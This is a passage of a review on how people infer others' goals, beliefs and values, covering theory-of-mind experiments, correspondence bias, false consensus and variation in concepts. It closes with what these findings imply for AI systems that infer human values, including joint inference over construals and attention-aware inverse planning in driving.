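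This reasoning could mislead an observer about someone who doesn't realise that she is missing anything. Alice never asks whether the building by the courtyard is open, though asking would take only a moment. An observer who reasons as these participants did might conclude that she already knows. Seeking information is a sign of ignorance that people are aware of, but concept misalignment often involves ignorance that they haven't recognised.

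### Failed plans and slips

An agent who knows all the facts can still plan badly. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether observers can infer such an agent's goal. Eighteen people watched agents try to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so an agent that uses its keys in the wrong order can lock itself out permanently.

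In one scene, the agent uses a key to open the first door on the way to the red gem without collecting the two other keys, then gets stuck at the second door. Participants recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never get there. A standard model, which assumes a nearly optimal agent with some random error, instead shifted towards inferring that the agent wanted the yellow gem, because that was the only gem it could reach without a key.

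Alanqary and colleagues allow for three kinds of mistake. Their simulated agent plans only a few steps ahead, carries out those steps and then plans again. It sometimes makes a move it didn't intend. In a second experiment, in which agents stack lettered blocks to spell a word, it can also confuse its goal, for example by spelling "paer" when it means "pear". The 27 participants in that experiment inferred that the agent meant "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The standard model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

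Across the 16 scenes in each experiment, the full model, which allows for all the relevant mistakes, had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgments about gems and 0.86 with their judgments about words. Simpler models did slightly better on unintended moves, and in the word task the standard model also did well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that those plans took only a move or two to undo, so they looked like random slips. They chose each model's settings to fit the human answers, although the full model did well with most of the settings they tried.

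People could infer an agent's goal despite a mistake, even if they couldn't describe the mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether a mistake had occurred, 81% of participants detected one in the gem task and 70% in the word task, but they correctly identified unintended moves as unintended only 20% of the time.

The model assumes that agent and observer share the same picture of the environment. Its simulated agent judges how promising a position is by its distance from the gem, ignoring locked doors, so it moves as if the doors were not there until it thinks far enough ahead. This is close to leaving the doors out of its construal, except that the agent would find the right plan if it searched for longer, whereas someone who has left something out of her construal won't find it by thinking further ahead within the same construal.

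### Personal habits

Some odd movements have nothing to do with what a person wants or knows. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, proposed that observers judge how efficiently someone moves by comparing the movement with that person's usual way of moving, not with the best possible route. If a woman always walks in a zigzag, another zigzag is no evidence that she is avoiding something.

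In the first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar movements and discounted them when working out its goal. In the second, people explained unnecessary movements in their own words. Whether they mentioned a goal depended on how the movement compared with the agent's usual efficiency, not on how efficient the path was. The conference proceedings contain only an abstract, without sample sizes or statistics, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

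Learning a personal baseline would help in the mazes. An observer who has watched an agent walk round every block, even those with nothing in particular behind them, could stop treating its detours as evidence about pink and yellow. The observer would not have to work out why the agent walks that way, which makes this method easier than joint inference but less useful to someone who wants to help the agent.

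### Thinking about other minds without being asked

Many of these participants had to answer questions about what an agent believed or wanted, and being asked may have led them to think about the agent's mind. *Adults Represent Others' Logical Inferences Even When It Is Unnecessary* describes four online experiments that avoid this problem. An object could be in one of three places. Participants and an agent each saw evidence that ruled out one or two of the places, so they could reach different conclusions about where the object was. Participants then rated how likely an outcome was from their own point of view, which they could do without paying attention to the agent.

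In three of the experiments, participants gave higher ratings to an outcome that only they could rule out than to one that the agent could rule out too. The agent's conclusion had influenced their own judgment. The effect held even when the agent's conclusion took several steps of reasoning, but it was absent in the experiment that demanded the most of participants, and people differed considerably. Observers may therefore track what others could conclude when they have attention to spare, and stop when a task gets harder.

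A person's decisions can also show what they think about someone else. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, players looked for a treasure chest that might be behind a coloured barrier. They needed an amulet to pass a barrier, and only one of several wizards had it. At each step they could move or watch another character who might know which wizard to visit. Watching was worthwhile only if that character's route was likely to show where the amulet was.

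A model that infers the other character's goal and beliefs, then weighs the value of watching against its cost, closely matched the number of steps players spent watching. The correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 across four experiments, one of which included a novice who did not fully know the map. In the simplest experiment, the correlation was 0.66 for a model that weighed costs without considering the other character's mind. Players therefore used inferences about other minds to make decisions, not just to answer questions. However, they used these inferences to find an amulet, not to judge what anyone values.

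People also mention knowledge readily when they talk about machines. In the first study in *Can you see how I learn?*, nine people watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake and said what they thought was going on in its "brain". They made 36 remarks about what it knew and 23 about its goals. But one person thought it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, a goal it didn't have, since its rewards did not include safety.

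### Knowing a thing under one description

A difference in how two people describe the same object is closer to a difference in concepts. Developmental psychologists have studied this using objects with two identities, such as a rubber eraser that looks like a dice. Someone who has only seen the object knows that it looks like a dice but not that it is an eraser. He has the concept of an eraser but doesn't apply it to this object, and he isn't wrong about where anything is.

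Ian Apperly and Elizabeth Robinson found that children who could pass ordinary tests of false belief often had trouble when a character knew what an object was under one description but not another. They accepted that a character did not know a dice was also an eraser, but still expected him to go to it when he needed an eraser. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues later used simpler tasks and found that children succeed at about the same age as they pass ordinary tests, around four, which suggests that some of the earlier difficulty came from the tasks. Jason Low and Joseph Watts found that adults could say what a person who was mistaken about an object's identity would do, but their eye movements anticipated the person's action only when the mistake was about an object's location.

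These tasks mostly ask observers to predict an action from a known desire. To infer values, observers have to work backwards from the action to the desire. Suppose a boy needs to rub out a line and doesn't know that the dice on his desk is also an eraser. He crosses the room for a worn-out eraser instead. An observer who forgets what the boy doesn't know might conclude that he prefers worn-out erasers. The research on identity suggests that adults can avoid this mistake if they stop to think, but may make it if they answer quickly.

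Baker and colleagues say it is an open question whether models like theirs can handle beliefs of this kind. Their example is someone who finds the morning star beautiful, but less beautiful than the evening star. Both are the planet Venus, so a model that attaches one value to each object can't represent this opinion.

### How close these studies come to a difference in concepts

The table compares the main studies by what observers had to allow for, what they judged, and how they could tell what the agent knew or tended to do.

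| Study | What observers had to allow for | What they judged | How they could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, first experiment | A truck the agent couldn't see | Desires and beliefs | The display showed the agent's field of view |
| Evans and colleagues, third experiment | Temptation | Preference | From the agent's routes |
| Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, stairs | Stairs one puppet didn't know about | Strength of preference | The researchers told them |
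| Aboody and Jara-Ettinger | Ignorance of where the treasure was | Knowledge | From the effort the explorer made |
| Alanqary and colleagues | Short-sighted plans, slips and muddled goals | Goal | From the agent's actions |
| Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger | A peculiar way of moving | Goal | From the agent's earlier movements |

The evidence is strongest for limited sight and poor planning. In both cases, people's judgments followed the predictions of a detailed model over a range of scenes, and a model that assumed a well-informed or nearly optimal agent made mistakes that people did not. There is also good evidence that adults, and probably children, treat a choice as weaker evidence of preference when they know it was uninformed. The evidence on temptation is mixed, since people readily mention it but were evenly divided when they had to use it to infer a preference. The evidence on personal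 habits is promising but limited.

In all six studies, the agent and the observer could have agreed on a list of what might be true. The trucks might be in either spot, and there might or might not be stairs behind a door. An observer who allows for the agent's ignorance only has to suppose that the agent is unsure or wrong about an item on that list. Allowing for a missing concept requires more, because the observer has to imagine a list without that item. Research on identity comes closer to this case, but the person in those tasks still has the concept.

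Far fewer studies have observers infer values from the behaviour of someone who can see a thing but isn't taking it into account. The maze experiment is the most direct of these, despite the help its instructions gave. None of the experiments described here has observers infer the values of someone who lacks a concept altogether, like the woman who sees the bike lane as just the edge of the road.

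## When observers miss that others see a situation differently

In 1977 Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz staged a mock quiz show and randomly assigned people to be quizmasters or contestants. The quizmasters wrote questions about obscure things they knew, and the contestants usually couldn't answer them. People who watched concluded that the quizmasters were brighter than the contestants.

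Psychologists use the term correspondence bias for the error of concluding that someone's behaviour reflects a lasting trait, attitude or want when the situation is enough to explain it. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) reviews three decades of research on this error. If it is common, the observers who allowed so well for hidden food trucks may be less typical than they seem.

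### The Castro essays

The best-known experiments on the bias are in Jones and Harris (1967), *The Attribution of Attitudes*. In the first, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay about Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. They knew whether the exam question had told the writer to defend Cuba, to criticise it, or to choose either side. They then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). In the second experiment, the essays were opening speeches for a debate, and either the team's adviser or the writer had picked the side.

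| Average estimate of the writer's attitude | Exam, writer chose | Exam, side assigned | Debate, writer chose | Debate, side assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Castro essay | 59.6 | 44.1 | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Anti-Castro essay | 17.4 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 23.7 |
| Difference | 42.2 | 21.2 | 34.8 | 17.6 |

The readers made some allowance for the instruction. In both experiments, the difference between the two kinds of essay was half as large when the writer had no choice. But if the instruction was enough to explain the essay, there should have been no difference.

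The readers understood that the writer had been told which side to take. Those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at 2.1 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Having been in the writer's position didn't help either. Eight students wrote a pro-Castro speech under instruction before judging someone who had done the same, and their average estimate of the writer's attitude was 43.8, compared with 38.6 from seven students who had not. In a third experiment, students heard a recording in which an experimenter gave the speaker ready-made arguments for and against racial segregation. They still took a speech on an assigned side as a sign of the speaker's own views.

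Readers' estimates varied widely around these averages. In the exam experiment, the variance of the estimates for the assigned pro-Castro essay was more than eight times as large as for any other essay. Jones and Harris suggest that some readers almost entirely ignored the essay because of the instruction, while others gave more weight to what it said.

The writer and the readers knew about the instruction, so these experiments test whether observers allow for pressure, not whether they allow for the writer seeing the situation differently. They are still relevant because people who knew of a good reason to discount did so by only half on average.

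### Whether the readers were wrong

Discounting by half may be reasonable, because an instruction rarely makes everyone comply. Suppose 30 students in 100 support Castro, and a teacher tells all 100 to defend him. All 30 supporters do so, but 20 of the 70 opponents refuse. Supporters write 30 of the 80 pro-Castro essays, or 37.5%. So a reader who knows about the instruction should still think the writer of a pro-Castro essay is somewhat more likely than average to support him.

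Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, make this argument with a model in which

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

Here a is the probability that a person does something, s is how strongly the situation encourages it, and d is how strongly the person is inclined to do it. For example, a museum visitor with d = 1 donates 73% of the time when nobody is watching. If an attendant is watching the donation jar and s = 1.5, the visitor donates 92% of the time. An observer who sees a donation and knows s can use Bayes' rule to estimate d.

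For the Castro essays, Walker and colleagues suppose that a student with no opinion would write the assigned essay 88% of the time (s = 2) and that attitudes vary widely, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. On Jones and Harris's scale, an ideal reader with these assumptions would put pro- and anti-Castro writers about 40 points apart if the writers chose their side and about 25 if they didn't. The real readers of the exam essays put them 42 and 21 points apart, respectively.

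However, Walker and colleagues chose these values without measuring them. With such varied attitudes, many strong opponents would refuse, and only about 74% of students would write what the teacher told them to. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, who made a similar argument in 1995, asked participants how many people would comply, and the average answer was 85%. If we raise s until 85% comply, the ideal reader puts the assigned writers only about 16 points apart, slightly less than the 21 and 18 points for real readers. On these figures, sensible inference could explain most of what Jones and Harris found, and a small error could explain the rest.

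Morris and Larrick also found that participants' judgments about writers were consistent with the probabilities the same participants had given. This is better evidence for the rational account than the model's fit, because it doesn't depend on values the researchers picked.

But people can reason consistently from a bad estimate. In a 1980 study by Steven Sherman, nearly three quarters of students predicted that they would refuse to write an essay against their own opinion, but about two thirds of the students who were told to write one complied. Reeder, Fletcher and Furman (1989) had participants estimate the attitudes of other participants from essays they had actually written under instruction. These estimates were closer to the positions in the essays than the writers' own reports were.

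Walker and colleagues accept that people may misjudge particular kinds of pressure, but they regard this as a mistake about the situation, not a flaw in reasoning. The distinction is fair in a debate about human rationality, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what a writer thinks, because either mistake leads to the wrong answer.

A 1982 experiment by George Quattrone supports Walker and colleagues' account. He told readers that the writer of an essay on legalising marijuana already held the opinion in the essay, and the readers still inferred that the experimenters had pressured the writer. People who attributed all behaviour to character would not have inferred pressure. However, Walker and colleagues do not model the quiz show or experiments with distracted observers.

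### Four sources of the bias

Gilbert and Malone argue that several different mistakes produce the correspondence bias. To avoid it, an observer has to be aware of the agent's situation, know how people usually behave in it, see the behaviour accurately and correct any hasty first impression.

The students in Sherman's study misjudged how people usually behave. An observer who expects most people to refuse a request will think that someone who complies must have wanted to.

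Knowing about the situation can also distort what the observer sees. Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel showed people a silent film of a woman in an interview and told them she was discussing either sex or politics. People who learned the topic after the film made allowance for it, and judged her a less anxious person if the topic was sex than if it was politics. Those who learned the topic beforehand judged her more anxious if it was sex. Apparently they expected signs of anxiety and so saw more of them, too many to attribute entirely to the topic.

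Correcting a first impression takes attention. In a 1988 experiment by Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull, participants watched silent footage of a nervous-looking woman talking to a stranger, with subtitles naming the topics. These were either embarrassing, such as her sexual fantasies, or ordinary, such as her hobbies. Participants with nothing else to do took the topics into account when judging how anxious she was. Others had to memorise the topics as they watched, and they judged her to be an anxious person whatever she was discussing, without using what they were memorising to explain her nervousness.

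Gilbert and Malone warn against concluding that people usually make these mistakes. Psychologists design their experiments around pressures that people will underestimate, because those are the interesting ones, so the experiments show that the bias can happen but not how often it does. People can also err in the other direction, as when supervisors who watch an employee closely overestimate how much the watching explains the employee's honesty.

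### The situation as the agent sees it

The remaining source of the bias is observers' lack of awareness of the agent's situation. They may not know the facts, as when quiz-show viewers don't realise how hard the questions are. Or they may know the facts but not how the agent sees them, which Gilbert and Malone call the construal problem.

How a person construes a situation matters for some constraints on her behaviour but not for others. A contestant who faces an impossible question will fail to answer it however she sees the situation, but an audience can influence a speaker only through what the speaker believes about it. Gilbert and Malone imagine a senator who speaks in favour of abortion rights to a women's organisation. Her speech reveals little about her convictions, since any astute politician would say the same to that audience. But if she mistakenly believes she is addressing Catholic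 priests, it reveals a great deal.

The senator's mistake makes the speech stronger evidence, whereas Alice's has the opposite effect. So observers can't allow for someone's view of the situation just by becoming less confident in every case. They have to work out what the action would mean to someone with that view.

According to Gilbert and Malone, observers often assume that the agent sees what they see. Gilbert and Malone attribute this partly to the difficulty of setting aside one's own knowledge and partly to naive realism, which Dale Griffin and Lee Ross described in 1991. A naive realist thinks that eyes work like video cameras, recording the same scene for everyone, and so has no reason to wonder how a courtyard looks to Alice. If she does something surprising, the naive realist will look for the explanation in her character or wants. Ross and his colleagues argued that naive realism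 also leads people to see those who disagree with them as biased.

### False consensus

Some evidence about how people treat others' interpretations of a situation comes from research on false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own choices. In a 1977 study, Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students whether they would wear a signboard reading "Eat at Joe's". Both those who agreed and those who refused thought their own choice was typical, and they drew conclusions about the character of people who chose differently.

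In *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990), Thomas Gilovich proposed that this happens partly because people choose based on how they construe the options, and forget that others may construe them differently. For example, someone who refuses the signboard may be picturing jeering crowds, while someone who agrees may be picturing a quiet stroll. Each would probably make the other's choice if they pictured what the other did. Gilovich found that false consensus tended to be larger for questions that left more room for interpretation, as his explanation predicts.

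This is the same mistake that an observer makes about Alice, except that it concerns people in general rather than a particular agent. Comparing existing questions gives suggestive rather than conclusive evidence, because people may also rely more on their own answer when a question is vague and they have little else to go on. However, Gilovich also found the same effect in an experiment.

### One's own knowledge

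People also find it hard to ignore a fact that the agent doesn't know. Gilbert and Malone describe a 1994 study by Boaz Keysar in which participants were told that Linda ate at a restaurant Ely had recommended and disliked it. She then left him a note calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". Participants knew her opinion, so they took the note as sarcastic. They expected Ely to take it that way too, although he didn't know she had disliked the meal.

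Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr found a similar error in people's actions in 2003. Participants followed a director's instructions to move objects around a grid. Each participant had hidden an object in a bag, so they knew what was in it and knew that the director did not. The director sometimes described an object that both could see in words that fitted the hidden object better. For instance, the director might say "the tape" to mean a cassette in plain view when the bag held a roll of sticky tape. Participants often took the director to mean the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag. This also happened when they thought the director had a false belief about what was inside.

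The mistake was easy to make because the hidden object matched the director's words better. Participants had to resist the most natural reading of the instruction as well as remember what the director knew. The director was also following a script. Robert Hawkins, Hyowon Gweon and Noah Goodman reported in 2021 that speakers who choose their own words give fuller descriptions when part of the grid is hidden from them, and that the scripts in earlier studies were less informative than listeners had reason to expect. It is reasonable for listeners to rely partly on the speaker to allow for the difference in what each can see, as long as the speaker does so.

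This defence does not help someone observing an agent like Alice, who is not trying to communicate and so won't adjust her walk to make her reasons clear. The observer has to consider her point of view unaided, and the grid experiments suggest that people do not always do so, even when they know exactly what the other person is missing.

### Different concepts behind the same word

In all these cases, the observer and the agent could have described the situation using the same concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied whether people share the same concepts, and whether they know when they don't.

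The researchers recruited 1,799 people online and gave each a single word, the name of either an animal or an American politician. Someone with the word "finch" answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. There were 36 pairs, and each appeared twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not answering at random. With each answer, they also guessed how many people in 100 would agree with them.

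To count the variants of each concept, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The model favours few groups and adds one only when that makes the answers noticeably easier to predict. The researchers tuned it so that the expected agreement within a group was about the same as a person's agreement with herself (88%). With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

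A larger sample would probably contain more groups, so they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of the animals. The basic formula is

estimated total = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If many groups have only a single member, there are probably others that the sample missed altogether. Suppose 100 people fall into eight groups, four of which have one member and two of which have two. The estimate is then 8 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 12. Marti and colleagues used a refined version of the formula. They summarise their results as at least ten to thirty variants for common nouns, though the numbers that they found in their samples were lower for several animals.

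The groups may not each have a different concept, because similarity depends on what one is comparing. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds and like a seal because both swim, so two people who know the same things about penguins can still give different answers. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in a second experiment they instead asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. They found similar numbers of groups, 6 to 11 for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. But people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, and disagreed about whether they are graceful, which looks more like different evaluations of the same animal than different concepts of a seal.

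The guesses about agreement are more relevant to observers. People expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even those whose answer hardly anyone shared usually thought they were in the majority. Guesses rose only for answers that more than about 80% of people shared. Marti and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards believing that others share their concepts.

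A reasonable person who knew only her own answer would also guess two thirds. If she starts by considering every possible split between two answers equally likely, and then counts her own answer as one observation, the expected proportion of people who agree with her is 2/3 by Bayes' rule. This guess is too high when she is in a minority and too low when nearly everyone agrees with her, so whether it is too high on average depends on how much people agree overall.

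Marti and colleagues report that people agree with each other 50% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and say that two random people are as likely to disagree as agree. Those figures can't be right for questions with two possible answers. If a proportion p of people give one answer, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than a half. The reported figures must therefore measure something else, so they don't show that a guess of two thirds is too high overall.

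The finding that still holds is that people are bad at telling which of their answers are unusual, although the rank correlation of 0.45 between expected and actual agreement suggests they have some idea. This makes it harder for observers to allow for an agent's concepts, because they need to know where those concepts are likely to differ from their own. However, participants didn't watch anyone act, so the study shows a possible cause of mistaken inferences about values but doesn't show people making them.

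### Harder problems

An observer can also fail because there is too much to work out. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018), 47 adults in Japan watched an agent walk around a grid collecting coloured parts for a product. The grid held several copies of each part, so the agent could make any product in many ways. Participants saw part of the agent's path and rated how likely the agent was to be making each of four products.

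They compared these ratings with the predictions of two models over nine tasks. The first, full inverse planning, considers every way of making each product, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings. The second assumes that observers favour plans that are easy to predict from the agent's actions so far, and its correlation was 0.92.

The full inverse planning model fitted people worse when the agent had more types of part left to collect, and so more possible plans. The correlation between the number of types left and the model's fit was −0.71 (p = 0.03). For the model biased towards predictable plans, the correlation was 0.12, indistinguishable from zero.

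This is weak evidence for a general rule about complexity. In six of the nine tasks, the agent had only one type of part left, so the trend depends on the other three. Nakahashi and Yamada also designed every task so that the two models would differ on the most likely product. That is a good way to decide between the models, but it exaggerates how far people depart from full inverse planning in ordinary situations. The full model also fit a few people better.

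The agent in these tasks could see the whole grid, so observers had no difference in construal to allow for. But the same difficulty could stop observers from noticing a difference when there is one. In Nakahashi and Yamada's example, a robot collects the parts of a key for one of two doors. It passes up a shorter way of collecting the parts for the orange key, which suggests that it wants the green key, but Nakahashi and Yamada expect people to overlook this and say orange. In the blocks-and-notches mazes, a detour past a convenient notch is a useful clue only to an observer who has worked out that the notch would have been quicker. In a complicated street, an observer may see Alice take a long way round without realising that there was a shorter one.

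### Three ways to reconcile the evidence

At least three explanations could account for why observers do well in some experiments and badly in others. People may be able to allow for another person's view but seldom do so unprompted. They may allow for information the other person lacks but not for the different categories that person uses. Or they may succeed only when there are few alternatives to consider.

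The mazes could test all three explanations. The table shows what each one alone predicts would happen to the 70% of participants who were right about the decisive agent.

| Change to the maze experiment | Seldom unprompted | Not for different categories | Only with few alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the hint that people may overlook notches | Fewer right | Little difference | Little difference |
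| Keep a hint, but say that some people have no idea that blocks can have ways through | Little difference | Fewer right | Little difference |
| Describe many other features that people may also overlook | Little difference | Little difference | Fewer right |

Nobody has run these versions, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

The experiment with subtitles is good evidence that people sometimes fail to make allowances they are able to make. Participants with nothing to memorise used the topics to excuse the woman's nervousness, but those who were busy memorising didn't. Gilbert and Malone also describe work by Krull showing that where people start their reasoning depends on what they want to know. Observers trying to understand the woman start with her character, while those trying to understand the topic start with the topic. The instructions in the maze experiment pointed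 participants to what the agent might have missed.

However, a prompt is not always enough. Keysar asked participants directly how Ely would read the note, and Jones and Harris made sure that their readers knew about the instruction. Some people also need no prompt from the researchers, since many who saw the odd route to the doughnut shop thought of a false belief on their own, perhaps because the route was odd. Alice's walk to the franchise is not odd, because people who like fast food walk to fast-food restaurants every day. An observer will probably be least likely to consider how she sees the courtyard when her behaviour already makes sense.

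The explanation based on categories is half wrong, because people also failed to allow for missing information in the cases of the restaurant note and the object in the bag. Its claim that people are bad at allowing for different categories fits what Marti and colleagues found about expected agreement. But their participants predicted strangers' answers to questions about finches, while participants in the successful experiments watched an agent move around a map. These tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that categories explain the different results.

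A limit on how many alternatives people can consider would explain why they did well with two goals and two construals in the mazes, or with three trucks and two parking spots. Nakahashi and Yamada's results also fit this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people also made mistakes when there were only two alternatives. Ely could read the note in only two ways, and the debater could only be for Castro or against him.

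The evidence therefore favours a modified version of the first explanation. People allow for another person's view when something draws their attention to it, such as a hint, a wall that blocks the line of sight or a strange route, and when they have attention to spare. More alternatives leave them less spare attention, so the limit on alternatives fits into this account.

We don't yet know whether people find it particularly difficult to recognise that an agent uses different categories, the question that bears most directly on concept misalignment. A person can notice that a wall blocks someone's view, or remember that a note's reader wasn't at the dinner. It is less clear what would alert an observer that the woman in the bike lane divides the street into two parts rather than three. Testing whether categories pose a particular difficulty would require the experiment in the table's middle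 row, which keeps the paths, the number of possibilities and the prompt the same and changes only what the agent lacks.

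## What the findings imply for AI systems that infer human values

Rane and colleagues end their paper with practical cases in which a machine could mistake a person's lack of knowledge for a preference. Some people do not apply for federal financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A system that takes this for lack of interest may stop mentioning the support to people who need to hear about it. Similarly, if a driver starts to merge without seeing a car in the blind spot, an intelligent braking system should not conclude that the driver wants to hit it.

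The argument from research on human observers to the design of such systems has four steps:

1. A system that learns values from behaviour has to assume something about how people see their situation.
2. People often see it differently from the system.
3. Human observers infer values better because they allow for such differences.
4. A system that made the same allowance would also infer values better.

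For the first case, suppose that 80% of eligible families would want the support, that 90% of families who know about it and want it apply, and that nobody else applies. If no application arrives from a family, a system that assumes every family knows about the support will lower its estimate of the probability that the family wants it from 80% to 29%. If half of all eligible families have never heard of the support, the correct estimate is 69%.

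The braking case supports the argument less directly. Any sensible designer would rule out the possibility that drivers want collisions, so the system would treat the merge as a slip and brake anyway. But whether the driver has seen the other car still affects what the driver will do next. Suppose one driver in 100 misses the car and keeps merging, while a driver who has seen it drifts towards it by accident in 5% of half-second intervals. After one interval of drifting, there is a 17% chance that the driver has not seen the car. After two it is 80%, and after three it is 99%. A system that allowed only for random slips would keep predicting that the driver was about to steer back.

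### Copying people or asking them

A system could copy what people do instead of inferring their values, but it would then copy their oversights too. A system that infers only people's rewards implicitly assumes that they see everything it sees.

Asking people is a more serious alternative. If someone asked Alice why she never goes to the bakery on weekdays, she would say that she can't get in. A system couldn't establish that by observing her walks to the franchise, however many it saw. Where people have time to answer, a system should usually ask. But the driver in the middle of a merge has no time, and a family can't request support it has never heard of. The system also needs a reason to ask Alice about the bakery, and it has none if it already treats her preference for fast food as certain. Joint inference can supply a reason by showing that an oversight would explain her behaviour just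 as well.

What people say can also conflict with what they do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares AI agents that predict people's choices from their stated preferences with agents that use their earlier choices. When the two predictions conflicted, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, was significantly more likely to follow the stated preferences than one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The paper suggests this reflects how the two companies train their models. Someone whose words and actions disagree may therefore get different treatment depending on which company's model they use.

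Neither always trusting what people say nor always trusting what they do is right for everyone. Alice's praise for the bakery is better evidence of what she values than her weekday walks, but a man who says he wants to eat healthily and buys doughnuts every day may be describing the person he would like to be. To decide whether to trust the words or the behaviour, a system needs to explain why they conflict, and a difference in construal is one possible explanation.

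### When the system is wrong about the situation

A system can safely ignore the many simplifications in people's planning that don't affect what they do. In the driving simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, drivers who tended to overlook parked cars mostly noticed them anyway, because hitting one would have had such serious consequences. If real people are similar, the oversights that matter most will involve moderately important things, or things people can't see at all, like the car in the blind spot.

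A harder problem is that the person may be right and the system wrong. Rane and colleagues also describe a teenager who does not realise that vaping has the same health risks as smoking, and they say we should not interpret the teenager's vaping as a desire to damage their lungs. That is surely correct, but British health authorities tell smokers that vaping is much less harmful than smoking. A teenager who thinks the risks differ may be better informed than a system that treats them as equal.

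The mathematics assumes that the observer knows the true transition function and the agent may not, but a real system has only its own estimate of that function. If its map shows that the building by the courtyard is open, it will treat Alice's detour as an oversight, even if she knows that a guard turns people away. A better system would also consider construals that include things missing from its own map. People did something similar in the experiment by Baker and colleagues when they worked out from an agent's movements that a food cart was closed.

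### Agreement with people and accuracy

Many studies of human observers measure how well a model's conclusions match people's, rather than how often people are right. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distinguish these two measures. The study used a large set of people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. These choices correlated at only 0.48 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. In tests from 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reason step by step and predict what people would choose. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. When asked what monkeys would choose, it gave answers closer to the human choices than its predictions for people had been.

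Liu and colleagues also gave the models a task from a 2017 study of people. An observer sees someone choose between groups of sweets, and ranks 47 such choices by how strongly each suggests a liking for one particular sweet. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes choosers are nearly rational, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's. A system can therefore agree almost perfectly with human observers while sharing their tendency to expect too much rationality. It is less clear that this tendency led to any mistakes about the sweets, because the 47 choices were invented, so there were no real likings to check the rankings against, and people may choose sweets more sensibly than gambles.

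A system that gives the same answers as people may reach them differently. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can give the right products without calculating anything. A program that matched people's judgments about the maze agents with a rule of thumb could fail if the mazes changed.

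In the maze experiment, 70% of participants correctly inferred the hardest agent's preferences. Those preferences were known, so the figure measures accuracy and not just agreement with a model. But it covers only one agent, and people do much worse in other settings. The claim that human observers infer values better because they allow for construals is the weakest of the four steps.

The case for building AI systems that infer a person's concepts and values together does not depend on whether people do the same. Joint inference did better than reward-only inference in simulations by Rane and colleagues, which involved no human judgment. The research on people is more useful for choosing a system's starting assumptions, such as which things people tend to overlook. A system should be judged by how well it infers the values of the person it observes, and its developers can check this by telling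 people what they have missed and seeing what they choose next.

### From two construals to thousands

Success in the mazes is little evidence that joint inference would work on a real street. The mazes had only two goals and two construals. If a person may or may not have each of 15 features in mind, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, construals, and the system has to combine each one with every set of values it is considering.

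Banerjee and colleagues have made some progress on this with a method they call attention-aware inverse planning. In their model, a driver forms a construal C with a probability that depends on its value and on the driver's habits of attention:

P(C | λ) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + Σ λ_i φ_i(C)), summing over types of object i

VOR(C) is the value of the construal, allowing for the effort of keeping it in mind. φ_i(C) is the number of objects of type i, such as patches of ice, that the construal includes. λ_i is the driver's tendency to notice that type of object, and is negative for a driver who tends to ignore it. The program looks for the values of λ that make the observed trips most probable, where

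P(trip | λ) = Σ P(trip | C) × P(C | λ), summing over C

The program was mostly successful at estimating the habits of the 1,000 simulated drivers, but they drove in a small grid world where it could work through every construal. For more realistic traffic, the researchers took ten scenes from recordings published by the self-driving car company Waymo. They chose scenes in which drivers had to merge, give way or change lanes. They limited each construal to a single other vehicle, so a scene with 15 vehicles had 15 construals instead of 32,768.

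They also avoided working out a new plan for each construal by taking a neural network that could already drive and hiding all but one of the other vehicles from it. Its driving then showed what someone who noticed only that vehicle would do. When the network could see only a vehicle ahead that it had to pass, it drove much as it did when it could see everything. When it could see only a vehicle behind, it headed straight for its goal and crashed.

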